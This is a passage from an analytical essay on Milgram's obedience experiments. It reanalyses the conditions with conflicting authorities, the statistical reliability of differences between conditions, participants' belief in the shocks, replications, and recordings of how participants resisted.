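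The book's figures fit part A, and later accounts repeat its finding of zero obedience. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, gives 0 percent for the condition in which two experimenters disagree, and *The Obedience Experiments* lists the result as 0 of 20. Even for part A, the two records do not match exactly, because one has every session ending at 150 volts and the other has a man giving one more shock.

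Part A shows how people react at the moment two authorities openly disagree. Haslam and colleagues used Part B because participants could go all the way to 450 volts, which makes it easier to compare with the other conditions. But the meaning of its result depends on how it was staged. If the softer experimenter gave in or left, the 16 who did not finish were resisting a single authority whose colleague had just contradicted him. If both men kept giving orders, those 16 still had one experimenter on their side.

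Whether zero or four of the 20 participants obeyed to the end, the rate is far below the baseline. Four of 20 is a drop of 42.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 66), and zero of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 percent. The discrepancy matters more for Milgram's claim that not one participant "took advantage" of the order to go on. That was true at first, but four people eventually followed the order to the end.

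In their pooled analysis, Haslam and colleagues found that inconsistent directions lowered obedience, with a coefficient of −2.01, while having a second experimenter made no difference in itself. The analysis covers 740 participants, but this coefficient rests on only 40 of them. Just two conditions had two experimenters, and in only one of these did they count as inconsistent, so the model has to estimate the effect by comparing the two. In the other, the experimenter becomes learner condition described below, 13 of 20 finished. Dividing the number who finished by the number who did not, and taking logarithms, gives the published coefficient:

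ln(4/16) − ln(13/7) = −1.39 − 0.62 = −2.01

The coefficient would have had no finite value if the analysis had used the book's zero instead of the four. The pooled analysis therefore reflects only the difference between two groups of 20 and is not independent support for the effect of disagreement.

### Who said stop, and who said go on

In three other conditions, one person ordered the participant to stop and another ordered them to continue. The conditions differed in who these two people were and in whether the one who wanted to stop was receiving the shocks.

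| Condition | Who said stop | Who said go on | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The learner | The experimenter | 25 of 40 |
| Conflicting instructions | The experimenter | The learner | 0 of 20 |
| Role reversal | The experimenter, in the learner's chair | An ordinary man at the desk | 0 of 20 |
| Experimenter becomes learner | One experimenter, in the learner's chair | Another experimenter at the desk | 13 of 20 |
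| Good/bad experimenter | One experimenter at the desk | Another experimenter at the desk | 0 of 20 in the book, 4 of 20 in part B |

(Anyone who looks these up by number should know that condition 12 is conflicting instructions in the book and role reversal in the archive.)

In the conflicting instructions condition, the experimenter who called a halt admitted that finishing would be valuable for the study but said the learner's reaction ruled it out. The learner answered that he had come "to do a job". Milgram concluded that participants thought the learner had fewer rights over himself than the experimenter had over him, and that the source of an order mattered rather than its content.

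The result does not show that the source of the orders determined what participants did, because the content of the orders had changed too. The experimenter was now asking participants to stop shocking the learner, so obedience, kindness and a wish to go home were all reasons to stop. Milgram conceded that he had changed too much at once to identify the cause. In a better test, the experimenter would have given no opinion while the learner asked for more shocks.

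The role reversal condition used a pretext to put the experimenter in the learner's place. The confederate who was supposed to be the learner, "Mr. March", said he was afraid of the shocks and would take part only if he saw someone else go through it first. The experimenter complained that volunteers were hard to find and that he had to finish that evening, then agreed to go first if March took his turn afterwards. March sat at the experimenter's desk while the participant shocked the experimenter. At 150 volts the experimenter shouted that it was enough, but March insisted that they keep to the agreement.

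All 20 participants stopped at once, and many ran into the next room to unstrap the experimenter. They often sympathised with him and treated March as if he were mad. Many said they had stopped out of humanity, and strongly denied that they would have continued with an ordinary man in the chair.

In the "experimenter becomes learner" condition, one experimenter took the learner's place while another gave the orders. The participant met both experimenters, and they learned by telephone that the fourth person was not coming. Because the experimenters badly needed the data, they tossed a coin to decide who would fill in. A rigged draw with the participant then made the loser the learner. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, and his colleague ordered the participant to continue. Thirteen of 20 participants went to 450 volts.

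That is the same 65 percent as in the coronary trouble condition, where the learner was an ordinary volunteer. Milgram wrote that the experimenter in the chair did no better than a victim without authority. With groups of this size, though, the interval for the difference runs from a 26-point fall in obedience to a 26-point rise, so his rank may have protected him somewhat. By Milgram's account, all the scores but one were either at the point where he demanded his release or at the end, so six of the seven refusers stopped as soon as he demanded it. In the baseline, only five of the 15 refusers stopped at that point. Perhaps a researcher's demand was more persuasive to the few people it persuaded at all, but these numbers are too small to settle it.

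### Order, status or clarity

A clear order to stop does not seem to be enough by itself, whoever gives it. In the baseline, the learner repeatedly orders the participant to stop, and most participants continue. A learner in pain may lack the standing to end a study, but 13 people also ignored the experimenter in the chair, who had helped to run the study a few minutes earlier. In the game show by Beauvois and colleagues, the production assistant's protest had little more effect, although the assistant was not receiving shocks. Participants gave 20.6 of the 24 shocks on average with the protest, compared with 21.9 without it.

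Two of Milgram's conditions are also evidence against the idea that refusal depends on the status of the person who says stop. In both "role reversal" and "experimenter becomes learner", an experimenter in the learner's chair demanded to be let out at 150 volts. The main difference was who wanted the shocks to go on. In the first it was an ordinary man named March, and nobody continued, while in the second it was another experimenter, and 13 of 20 participants continued to the end.

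The peer authority condition supports this reading. When an ordinary man gave the orders and another ordinary man was the learner, 16 of 20 participants refused to go on. All 20 stopped when an experimenter was in the chair. A difference of four people could easily be chance, so most of the role reversal result may come from March's lack of authority rather than special respect for the experimenter. Participants said they would also have stopped shocking an ordinary man, but Milgram thought they were wrong. He was probably right if an experimenter gave the orders, but most would probably have stopped if March gave them.

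So far, participants seem to continue when someone with a recognised right to direct them tells them to. But in the good/bad experimenter condition, one such person told them to continue, with all the usual prods, and they stopped. The rule therefore also requires that nobody with an equal right tells them the opposite. Milgram argued that people follow whoever ranks highest, even by a very small margin, and cannot act when the authorities rank equally. An experimenter who accepted the victim's role in the chair ranked below his colleague, and Milgram compared him to a king in a dungeon, who keeps his title but can no longer command.

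This rule fits all the results in the table, but Milgram arrived at it after seeing them. He reports no separate measure of who participants thought was in charge, so he had to infer rank from which man they followed. An explanation like that can fit almost any outcome. He could have made the rule testable by asking participants, shortly before the 150-volt shock, who was in charge.

It is also unclear whether disagreement paralysed participants, as Milgram thought, or whether they sided with the experimenter who wanted to stop. A participant who does nothing gives no shocks, so the two look the same. Two tests that Milgram did not try could distinguish them. In one, the machine would raise the voltage by itself unless the participant pressed a button. Confused participants would let it run, while those who sided with the experimenter who wanted to stop would press the button. In the other,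 the experimenters would disagree about something harmless, such as which list of words to use, to test whether disagreement alone paralysed participants.

Another explanation is that the second experimenter changed what participants believed about the danger. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants took the experimenter's calm during the screams as a sign that nothing was really wrong. Don Mixon later had people role-play the procedure. According to *The Obedience Experiments*, far fewer obeyed when he made it seem that the learner might be harmed, though people may behave differently when they are role-playing. When one of Milgram's two experimenters said that the learner was in pain and they could not go on, participants lost that reassurance. A researcher shouting from the learner's chair should also have alarmed them, since he knew the equipment, but the experimenter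 at the desk stayed calm and nobody beside him disagreed. The researcher's willingness to take the shocks may even have made them seem safe.

On this account, a second authority raises refusal mainly by providing credible information, so a disagreement about procedure that did not mention the learner's pain should raise it much less. If Milgram's account is right, such a disagreement should raise refusal just as much.

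### Obeying an order to stop

The conflicting instructions condition cannot show which participants would have refused, because stopping on the experimenter's order is not refusal. If its 20 participants were like those in the coronary trouble condition, about 13 would have gone to the end under the usual orders. The other seven might have refused on their own, but the experimenter told them to stop first.

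The two unanimous results therefore do not show that participants acted on conscience, even though none went to 450 volts in either condition. Like the carte blanche condition, they are evidence against the idea that people were looking for an excuse to hurt someone, since the learner in one condition and March in the other offered an excuse and nobody took it.

Stopping in the good/bad experimenter condition is harder to classify. An experimenter told these participants that they had no choice but to continue, and they did not continue, which meets the definition of refusal. Yet they were also obeying his colleague. They did not have to judge for themselves that the experiment was wrong, or set their own opinion against everyone who ran it. Some surely did object to the shocks, and the softer experimenter made it easy for them to act on that objection. Others may have stopped only because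 the orders cancelled out, and would have resumed once someone told them who was in charge. (The same uncertainty arises for an AI system whose developers rank the people who may instruct it, a subject for a later section.)

The four people who finished in part B may have been of this second kind, but we cannot tell without knowing how Milgram restarted the session. It would be a clearer test of conscience if the softer experimenter changed his mind and both men then ordered the participant to continue, because anyone who still refused would do so without an authority's support.

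## How far the differences between conditions can be trusted

The good/bad experimenter condition had only 20 participants, while most of Milgram's other conditions had 40. Milgram also ran the conditions one after another, the experimenter strayed from his script, and some participants suspected that the shocks were fake. Any of these problems could create a difference between two conditions or hide one.

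### What groups of 20 and 40 can show

When two peers beside them refused, 4 of 40 participants (10 percent) obeyed. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 23 percent, which is the plausible range for the rate if Milgram had tested thousands of similar men in the same way. For the baseline, where 25 of 40 obeyed, the interval is about 47 to 76 percent. These ranges are so far apart that luck in who volunteered is very unlikely to explain the difference.

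The table covers the 21 conditions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, using the counts Haslam and colleagues took from Milgram's data sheets. It leaves out the conflicting instructions and role reversal conditions, where an experimenter wanted the shocks to stop and everyone stopped. Some people fell short of 450 volts without refusing. In the carte blanche and group choice conditions the experimenter ordered no increases, and some participants in the no experimenter condition secretly gave weaker shocks.

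| Condition | Did not reach 450 volts | Rate (95% interval) | Points above or below baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carte blanche | 39 of 40 | 97.5% (87 to 100) | +60 (44 to 76) |
| Group pressure to disobey | 36 of 40 | 90% (77 to 96) | +52.5 (35 to 70) |
| Intimate relationships | 17 of 20 | 85% (64 to 95) | +47.5 (26 to 69) |
| Group choice | 33 of 40 | 82.5% (68 to 91) | +45 (26 to 64) |
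| Good/bad experimenter, part B | 16 of 20 | 80% (58 to 92) | +42.5 (19 to 66) |
| Peer authority | 16 of 20 | 80% (58 to 92) | +42.5 (19 to 66) |
| No experimenter | 31 of 40 | 77.5% (62 to 88) | +40 (20 to 60) |
| Touch | 28 of 40 | 70% (55 to 82) | +32.5 (12 to 53) |
| Authority from afar | 25 of 40 | 62.5% (47 to 76) | +25 (4 to 46) |
| Proximity | 24 of 40 | 60% (45 to 74) | +22.5 (1 to 44) |
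| Learner's proviso | 24 of 40 | 60% (45 to 74) | +22.5 (1 to 44) |
| Bridgeport | 21 of 40 | 52.5% (37 to 67) | +15 (−7 to 37) |
| Different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% (35 to 65) | +12.5 (−9 to 34) |
| Teacher in charge | 9 of 20 | 45% (26 to 66) | +7.5 (−19 to 34) |
| Baseline | 15 of 40 | 37.5% (24 to 53) | |
| Remote | 14 of 40 | 35% (22 to 50) | −2.5 (−24 to 19) |
| Coronary trouble | 14 of 40 | 35% (22 to 50) | −2.5 (−24 to 19) |
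| Women | 14 of 40 | 35% (22 to 50) | −2.5 (−24 to 19) |
| Experimenter becomes learner | 7 of 20 | 35% (18 to 57) | −2.5 (−28 to 23) |
| Group pressure to obey | 11 of 40 | 27.5% (16 to 43) | −10 (−30 to 10) |
| Non-trigger | 3 of 40 | 7.5% (3 to 20) | −30 (−47 to −13) |

(The intervals for single rates use Wilson's method, which copes better than the textbook formula with small groups and rates near 0 or 100 percent.)

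Twelve of the 20 differences from the baseline have an interval that excludes zero. The other eight may still reflect real effects. When two groups of 40 have rates around one half, the interval excludes zero only if they differ by about nine people or more, so Milgram would usually have missed an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points.

If none of Milgram's changes had any effect, about one of 20 comparisons would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25 percent here. Five conditions pass the stricter threshold on an exact test: carte blanche, group pressure to disobey, intimate relationships, group choice and no experimenter. The good/bad experimenter, peer authority and non-trigger conditions fall almost exactly on it. Touch, authority from afar, proximity and the learner's proviso miss it.

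This correction is probably too strict for the effect of the learner's closeness. The proximity and touch conditions belong to a series in which obedience fell at every step, and the randomised Polish study by Dolinski and Grzyb also found that people obeyed less when the learner was in the room.

The same number of participants refused in the learner's proviso condition as in the proximity condition, but the proviso result is weaker evidence of an effect because Milgram had changed the actors before he ran that condition.

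Two pairs of conditions give a rough idea of how much results varied when little had changed. Haslam and colleagues coded "coronary trouble" and "different actors" identically because only the actors differed. They also coded "no experimenter" and "authority from afar" identically because in both, the experimenter explained the study, left and could be reached by telephone. Within each pair, the results differed by six people out of 40. A six-person gap between any two conditions is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

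### Pooling the conditions

Haslam and colleagues tried to learn more from these small groups by analysing them together. Their 21 conditions had 740 participants, of whom 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts. They described each condition by 14 features, such as whether the learner was a friend and whether the experimenter stayed in the room. They gave most features a 0 or a 1, and scored the learner's closeness from 0 to 3. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of obeying while holding the others constant:

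ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a participant goes to 450 volts, each x is a feature's score, and each b is the coefficient for that feature's effect. The odds are the number who obeyed divided by the number who did not, so the odds in the baseline condition are 25 to 15. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, which is how much that feature multiplies the odds. Eight features had a statistically reliable effect.

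| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio for obeying | Conditions with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter ordered no increases | −2.79 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Peers refused | −2.49 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | −2.03 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Experimenters disagreed | −2.01 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Experimenter left | −1.14 | 0.32 | 4 |
| Learner closer | −1.14 | 0.60 per step | 1 at each level except the usual one |
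| A peer took the experimenter's role | +1.37 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Someone else pressed the switches | +2.22 | 9.2 | 1 |

Refusing peers cut the odds of obeying to about a twelfth, the lack of orders to a sixteenth, and the experimenter's absence to a third. Odds ratios can make changes in obedience seem larger than they are. For example, an obedience rate of 57 percent corresponds to odds of about 1.34. Multiplying those odds by 0.32, the ratio for the experimenter's absence, gives 0.43, which is a rate of 30 percent.

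(The two coefficients of −1.14 do not mean the same thing. The one for closeness describes a trend across four levels on a standardised scale, and working back from the counts gives a ratio of about 0.60 for each step.)

The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the strongest features. The 95 percent interval is 0.03 to 0.27 for refusing peers and 0.03 to 0.13 for the lack of orders.

A more basic problem is that several features occur in only one condition. For these, the regression can do little more than restate that condition's result. The published coefficients imply that the model's reference condition has log odds of about 0.29, which is an obedience rate of 57 percent. (The actual baseline rate was 62.5 percent, but the model has to fit several overlapping conditions at once.) In the group pressure to disobey condition, four people obeyed and 36 did not:

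ln(4/36) − 0.29 = −2.20 − 0.29 = −2.49

The coefficient for refusing peers is the result from one group of 40, expressed on another scale. The other 700 participants only help to set the level it is compared with. The coefficient also includes the effects of everything else that was unusual about that condition, such as dividing the work among three teachers and the collapse of that arrangement when two of them left. The same applies to the coefficients for intimacy and for having someone else press the switches, and the coefficient for disagreement is based on only two groups of 20.

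The evidence for the lack of orders and for the experimenter's absence is better, because each feature occurs in several conditions that differ in other ways. But the data provide little check on the model's assumption that the effects add up, because the model estimates 17 numbers from 21 conditions that have only 19 distinct sets of codes. The model also doesn't allow for unexplained differences between conditions, such as the six-person difference in refusals between the coronary trouble and different actors conditions, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

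The model's estimate for peers in the experimenter's role can easily mislead. It implies that replacing the scientist with an ordinary man roughly quadrupled the odds of obedience, but 38 percent of participants obeyed under a peer, compared with 44 percent in the other conditions. Because the experimenter was also absent in both peer conditions, the model compares them mainly with the conditions where he gave orders by telephone or recording. Obedience to the teacher in charge, at 11 of 20 participants, was high compared with those conditions. Haslam and colleagues doubted that the effect was reliable.

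They also found that features on the experimenter's side and on the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well. This partly reflects what Milgram chose to vary and how strongly he varied it, but it still counts against any explanation that considers only one side.

### The experimenter's improvisation

The experimenter did not treat everyone in a condition alike, even allowing for what the script left to the participant, although the regression assumes that he did. Russell traces this criticism to the psychologist John Darley, who noticed in 1995 that even the transcripts in Milgram's book show the experimenter going beyond his prods. Darley thought the experimenter said whatever would keep the participant going. Gibson later identified five other prods that Milgram's official publications never mention. Gibson and Gina Perry also found that the experimenter repeated the scripted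 prods, changed their wording, used them out of order or left them out.

A participant's refusal counted only once the experimenter gave up. One woman whom he told 26 times to continue would have counted as a refuser in the early conditions, when he gave up after the fourth prod. Refusal rates therefore partly reflect how long the experimenter persisted.

The comparison between women and men is the one most clearly in doubt, because the experimenter may have pushed the women harder. In the women condition, 26 of 40 participants obeyed, the same number as among the men in the coronary trouble condition, and textbooks often conclude from this that women and men were equally obedient. Other evidence does support that conclusion. Blass found nine later studies with both male and female participants, and eight showed no difference between the sexes.

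If the experimenter grew more insistent over time, obedience should have risen in later conditions. Milgram ran every condition with a high refusal rate after the baseline, so the added insistence would have reduced most of the differences between those conditions and the baseline. It could also have exaggerated the rise in obedience in the non-trigger and group pressure to obey conditions, the only two where obedience exceeded the baseline by more than one person in 40.

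The drift does not seem to have been strong. A strong drift should have made obedience clearly higher in the last conditions with a lone teacher, a stranger as learner and an experimenter in the room. In those conditions, women and Bridgeport, 26 and 19 of 40 obeyed, compared with 25 and 26 in the earlier baseline and coronary trouble conditions.

The experimenter always knew which condition he was running, which is a harder problem to dismiss. He may have given up sooner in conditions where he or Milgram expected people to refuse. Counting the prods in each recorded session and comparing the counts across conditions would show whether he did.

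### Did participants believe in the shocks?

Someone who thinks the shocks are fake believes no one is being hurt, so his willingness to continue is weak evidence of obedience. Orne and Holland (1968) raised this objection in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, arguing that participants would have known, if only vaguely, that a Yale experimenter would never put a volunteer in real danger. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) accepts that the experiments demonstrate the influence of situations, but complains that the usual account leaves out how many participants doubted the shocks.

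Milgram replied that 80.1 percent of participants had said in a questionnaire that they believed the shocks were fully or probably real. But he did not publish an analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata, that compared the shock levels believers and doubters reached in each condition.

Gina Perry found Murata's analysis in the Yale archive and re-examined it with three colleagues in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of the 23 conditions, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. If belief were unrelated to behaviour, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about once in 100 times. Dolan reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (2019) that the data came from 656 questionnaires. Fifty-six percent of the respondents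 had defied the experimenter, and Perry says that believers were two and a half times as likely as the others to do so.

Perry and her colleagues concluded that participants defied the experimenter because they believed the learner was being hurt, and obeyed because they doubted it. The questionnaires cannot establish that these beliefs came first, because participants reported them after the session. By then, those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to remember doubts. Dolan notes that in an earlier study of 91 recorded interviews, most obedient participants justified themselves by saying that nobody was really being harmed. Those who had refused had a motive to remember believing that the learner was suffering, since this made their refusal look better. Both explanations may be partly right, but the questionnaires do not show how much each contributed.

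The philosophers John Doris and Edouard Machery and the psychologist Laura Niemi reject the objection, which they call the "incredulity hypothesis", as a general explanation of Milgram's data in *True believers* (2024). In the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that obedient and disobedient participants described very similar levels of belief.

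This seems to contradict Perry's result, but part of the disagreement may come from how each defines belief. Milgram's 80.1 percent includes people who thought the shocks were "probably" real, whereas Murata's comparison puts them among those who did not fully believe, together with people who were sure the experiment was a hoax. People with slight doubts can behave differently from the fully convinced even when almost everyone in both groups thought the learner was probably in pain.

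Evidence beyond the questionnaires suggests that many participants took the danger seriously. Elms watched about 100 of them through the mirror in the first summer, and he and Milgram were astonished by how intensely most of them reacted. People don't usually tremble over a shock they know is fake, though arguing with a stern scientist might have upset some participants anyway. Most participants in the first 18 conditions left without learning that the shocks were fake. According to Russell, the staff told them instead that the shocks had been milder than they looked because the machine's labels were meant for mice and small rats. One man later checked the obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner.

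In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had participants give real shocks to a puppy, which they could see jump and hear yelp. Blass reports that all of the women and 54 percent of the men obeyed to the end. Their obedience cannot be explained by a belief that the shocks were fake, though people may care less about a dog than about a man.

### Could disbelief produce the differences?

Disbelief that the shocks were real could have raised obedience in all of Milgram's conditions without causing the differences between them. It could explain why obedience fell when peers refused, for example, only if it was much less common in that condition than in the baseline.

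If believing in the shocks multiplied the odds of refusing by two and a half, as Perry's figure suggests, differences in belief cannot fully explain why more people refused when their peers did. In the baseline, 15 people refused and 25 did not, so the odds of refusing were 0.6. Even if nobody in the baseline had believed in the shocks and everybody with refusing peers had, the odds would have risen only to 1.5, a refusal rate of 60 percent, whereas the actual rate was 90 percent.

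Perry may have meant that believers' probability of refusing, rather than their odds, was two and a half times as high. Belief could then barely account for the 90 percent refusal rate, but only if nearly everyone with refusing peers believed the shocks were real and no more than about 3 percent of people in the baseline did. Those rates of belief are hard to reconcile with any reading of the questionnaires.

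A more realistic difference in belief would have a much smaller effect. If half of the participants in one condition believed that the shocks were real and nine in ten did in another, refusal would rise from 37.5 percent to about 46 percent by the odds version of Perry's figure. A difference of that size matters for comparisons such as Bridgeport, where some participants were openly suspicious of the surroundings, but not for the conditions at the top of the table.

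Doubt also seems to have been common in some conditions where obedience was low. Haslam and colleagues point out that, judging by Milgram's notes, participants found some conditions hard to take seriously. Milgram thought the peer authority condition was less believable than usual. If doubt explained the differences between conditions, obedience there should have been high, but 16 of 20 participants refused to follow the peer.

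In the good/bad experimenter and intimate relationships conditions, an experimenter's warning or a friend's voice could have made the danger seem more real. That change in belief may be part of the effect rather than an error in measuring it.

The best check would compare all the conditions using only participants who fully believed the shocks were real. Murata's figures should allow this for average shock levels. If the same arrangements lowered shock levels among these participants, doubt could not be the explanation, though people may still have revised their memories.

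### Other countries and later decades

Replications test whether Milgram's results depended on his staff, his volunteers or the period in which he worked. Blass collected 14 replications by other researchers in which the learner was out of sight, as in Milgram's standard conditions. Obedience ranged from 28 percent in the Australian experiment by Kilham and Mann to 91 percent in a 1970 American study of 57 women by Kenneth Ring and colleagues.

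The results show no clear national pattern. The eight American replications in his list average 65 percent obedience, and the six from elsewhere average 69 percent. The American results range from 30 to 91 percent, which is almost the whole international range. A single study from Australia or South Africa therefore tells us very little about people there, and the South African one, in which 87.5 percent obeyed, had only 16 participants.

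Blass also found no trend in obedience over time. He ranked these 14 studies and six of Milgram's own conditions by year of publication and by obedience rate, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.002. Adding four conditions in which the learner was in the same room barely changed it. But with only 20 results, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate rise or fall is still possible. The studies also end in 1985, so they can't show any later change.

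Most participants in one study obeyed even though they had just read about Milgram's experiment. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen had argued in 1973 that people who learn about a psychological finding can free themselves from it, in which case obedience might fall as Milgram's work became famous. Gloria Shelton tested this in a 1982 dissertation that Blass describes. Her participants read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answered questions about it. She then asked them to act as the experimenter and supervise a teacher, a confederate who grew distressed and begged to stop. Twenty-two of the 24 ordered the teacher to continue all the way to 450 volts, apparently without noticing that they were themselves obeying Shelton.

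Later studies have also found high obedience, but most tested it only up to a lower shock level than Milgram did. Burger's participants in 2006 continued past 150 volts at a rate similar to Milgram's. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, published in 2025, reports that 36 of 40 Polish participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches, though their learner never asked to be released.

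Most of these replications used the standard situation, so they show that high obedience is common but not that the differences between conditions are stable. The range Blass found is a reason for caution in comparing conditions from separate studies. Obedience in Ring's standard condition and in Kilham and Mann's differed by 63 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between Milgram's baseline and carte blanche conditions. A fair test of a condition needs its own comparison group, run by the same staff and drawn from the same pool of volunteers.

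Few of Milgram's contrasts have had such a test. Meeus and Raaijmakers found a large drop in obedience when the experimenter was absent, and results from the small French game-show group suggest the same effect. The randomised Polish study supports the effect of having the learner in the room, and Kilham and Mann's study supports the effect of letting someone else press the switch. The results for refusing peers are mixed. Obedience fell sharply in the German and Dutch studies, but Miller notes that Burger's single early refuser made no significant difference.

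## What participants said during and after the sessions

Obedience rates show how many people stopped in each condition, but the best clue to why they stopped is what they said. Milgram taped the sessions, and most of the recordings are in his archive at Yale. Few researchers studied them systematically for about fifty years, although Modigliani and Rochat did so for the Bridgeport condition in the 1990s.

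### Tapes, interviews and questionnaires

Participants on the session tapes speak before they know how the session will end, but they are addressing the experimenter and usually want something from him, such as reassurance or permission to leave. A man who says he could be sued may fear a lawsuit, or he may think the experimenter will take that risk more seriously than his feelings.

The actor who had played the experimenter interviewed each participant immediately after the session and secretly taped the interview. By then the participant knew whether he had finished, and he had to explain himself to the man who had given the orders.

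Milgram also mailed participants questionnaires in the following weeks and months, after he had told them the study's real purpose. Another item in the archive, *Data Analysis Cards* (1963), has 919 pages of their comments in coded form.

Participants' answers depended on when they were asked. Haslam, Reicher and others analysed the mailed questionnaires in 2015 and found that people felt happy and privileged to have taken part in important science. Few people talked like this in the interviews on the day, as Jarrett reported in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (2017). People can be proud of their part much more easily once they have learned that nobody was hurt than when they have just heard the screams.

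### Six ways of resisting

Matthew Hollander, then a graduate student in sociology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, bought and transcribed copies of 117 recordings from the baseline, proximity, women, Bridgeport and intimate relationships conditions, which had 180 participants in total. In *The repertoire of resistance* (2015), he used conversation analysis, which examines how each remark or pause responds to the one before. He found six ways in which participants resisted the order to continue, and ranked them by how explicit they were.

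| Form of resistance | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Silence and hesitation | Paused when the experimenter told him to continue |
| Groans, sighs and curses | Showed how hard it was to comply, often after a cry from the learner |
| Laughter | Laughed, usually uneasily, after an order |
| Talking to the learner | Asked, for example, whether he was happy to go on |
| Appealing to the experimenter | Asked whether they had to continue, or said that the learner was in pain |
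| "Stop try" | Said that he could not or would not go on |

Including laughter is controversial because earlier commentators took it as a sign of sadism. Hollander counted only laughter that followed an order, and thought participants used it to show they could cope. This interpretation is hard to prove from a recording, but it fits the nervous laughter Milgram described better than sadism does.

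Participants who eventually refused differed most from those who finished in their stop tries, in which they told the experimenter that they could not or would not continue. Jarrett (2015), in *The six forms of resistance shown by participants*, reports stop tries by 98 percent of those who refused and 19 percent of those who finished. The 98 percent figure is nearly true by definition, since people who refuse openly usually say so. The 19 percent figure is more informative because it shows how many participants tried to stop but still gave the 450-volt shock. The others who finished never went that far, however much they hesitated or complained.

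This limits how much Ross's button could have raised refusal by making it easier to leave. If the 19 percent holds for the baseline, about five of its 25 obedient participants tried to stop and gave in. If a button had released only those five, half of the 40 participants would still have gone to 450 volts. The effect would have been larger only if others also wanted to leave but never said so. Some surely did, but the tapes don't show how many.

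Jarrett also writes that only participants who refused spoke to the learner as a form of resistance. According to Hollander's own summary, however, both groups used all six forms, but differed in how and how often they used them. Barncard (2015), in *Infamous study of humanity’s ‘dark side’*, quotes Hollander as saying that those who refused seemed to resist earlier and in more varied ways. This extends what Modigliani and Rochat found in the Bridgeport condition, although Hollander's recordings include some of the same sessions.

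Most attempts to stop the experiment were mild, usually some version of "I can't do this anymore". Hollander had expected to hear people yelling at the experimenter or trying to open the learner's door. Barncard suggests that people who learned the techniques participants used to resist might be better able to stand up to an unethical order. But, as with the early protests in Bridgeport, resisting more may have been a sign that people were going to refuse rather than a cause of their refusal.

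### Reasons for stopping

Hollander and the sociologist Douglas Maynard then used the same 117 recordings to study the reasons participants gave for wanting to stop. Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light*, reports that two kinds of argument were common among those who refused. Some invoked the Golden Rule, saying they would want the experiment to end if they were the learner. Others argued that the learner should decide, as the professor of Old Testament had.

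Participants who refused were more likely than those who obeyed to appeal to the learner's feelings and wishes. Both groups also gave reasons that concerned themselves, such as the risk of legal action if they went on.

This is some evidence against Navarick's claim that people quit to escape their own distress. It also supports Packer's reading of the peak in refusals at 150 volts, since participants could hardly leave the decision to the learner until he had said what he wanted. But even participants who mainly wanted relief might have cited the learner's demand, because it gave them a ready-made argument and "he wants to stop" is more respectable than "I am upset". The tapes show which arguments people thought worth making to a scientist, which may differ from their reasons for stopping.

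### Arguing with the experimenter

The psychologist Stephen Gibson treats the sessions as arguments in which each side tries to persuade the other. In *Milgram's obedience experiments*, he analysed recordings from the baseline and women conditions and found that participants could draw the experimenter into negotiating over whether to continue. In some of these negotiations, the experimenter departed a long way from his script.

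In the baseline, the experimenter made trips out of the room, apparently to consult the learner. On the tapes, Gibson found Milgram and John Williams, who played the experimenter, discussing when to use this tactic. Williams later used it in ways that did not match what they had agreed. Milgram's own accounts of the prods are also inconsistent. In his 1965 report on the baseline, he mentions only "You have no other choice, you must go on!" and has the experimenter saying it whenever a participant tried to break off. In his other accounts, he describes a sequence of four prods.

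Participants could win such an argument by contradicting the last prod, as Rensaleer did, because the script had no fifth.

David Kaposi, a psychotherapist and lecturer at the Open University in Britain, studied 140 recordings to account for everything the experimenter did. In *‘Please continue’*, published by the university, he reports that the experimenter used the first prod nearly three times as often as all the others together, and that it almost always worked. One woman gave the 405-volt shock, heard nothing from the next room and asked whether the learner was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and after a silence she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch. When the experimenter tried to argue with participants, they tended to leave at once.

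Gibson reached a similar view of the stronger prods. According to its publisher, Cambridge University Press, his 2019 book *Arguing, Obeying and Defying* argues that orders only made things worse once the set-up had stopped persuading people. In a newsletter essay, *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins repeats a stronger claim by Reicher and Haslam that the fourth prod was the only direct order and that nobody continued after hearing it.

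The order of the prods could produce this pattern even if their wording made no difference. The experimenter said "Please continue" at even a slight hesitation. Only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, so they were the least likely to go on whatever he said next. Similarly, he had reason to argue mainly with people who were already arguing with him. The recordings therefore cannot show that a polite request works better than an order. An experiment could test this by giving some participants the first prod at their first hesitation and giving others the fourth.

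Many participants barely argued. Gibson (2019), in *From a Physical to a Rhetorical Metaphor*, considers the sessions in which people made little or no attempt to disobey. He objects to the usual picture of "binding factors" that hold participants in place as if by physical force. He argues that the arrangement of the experiment was itself persuasive, and that these participants needed no orders. This is hard to test, because someone persuaded by the set-up sounds the same on tape as someone afraid to speak.

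### The neglected memory test

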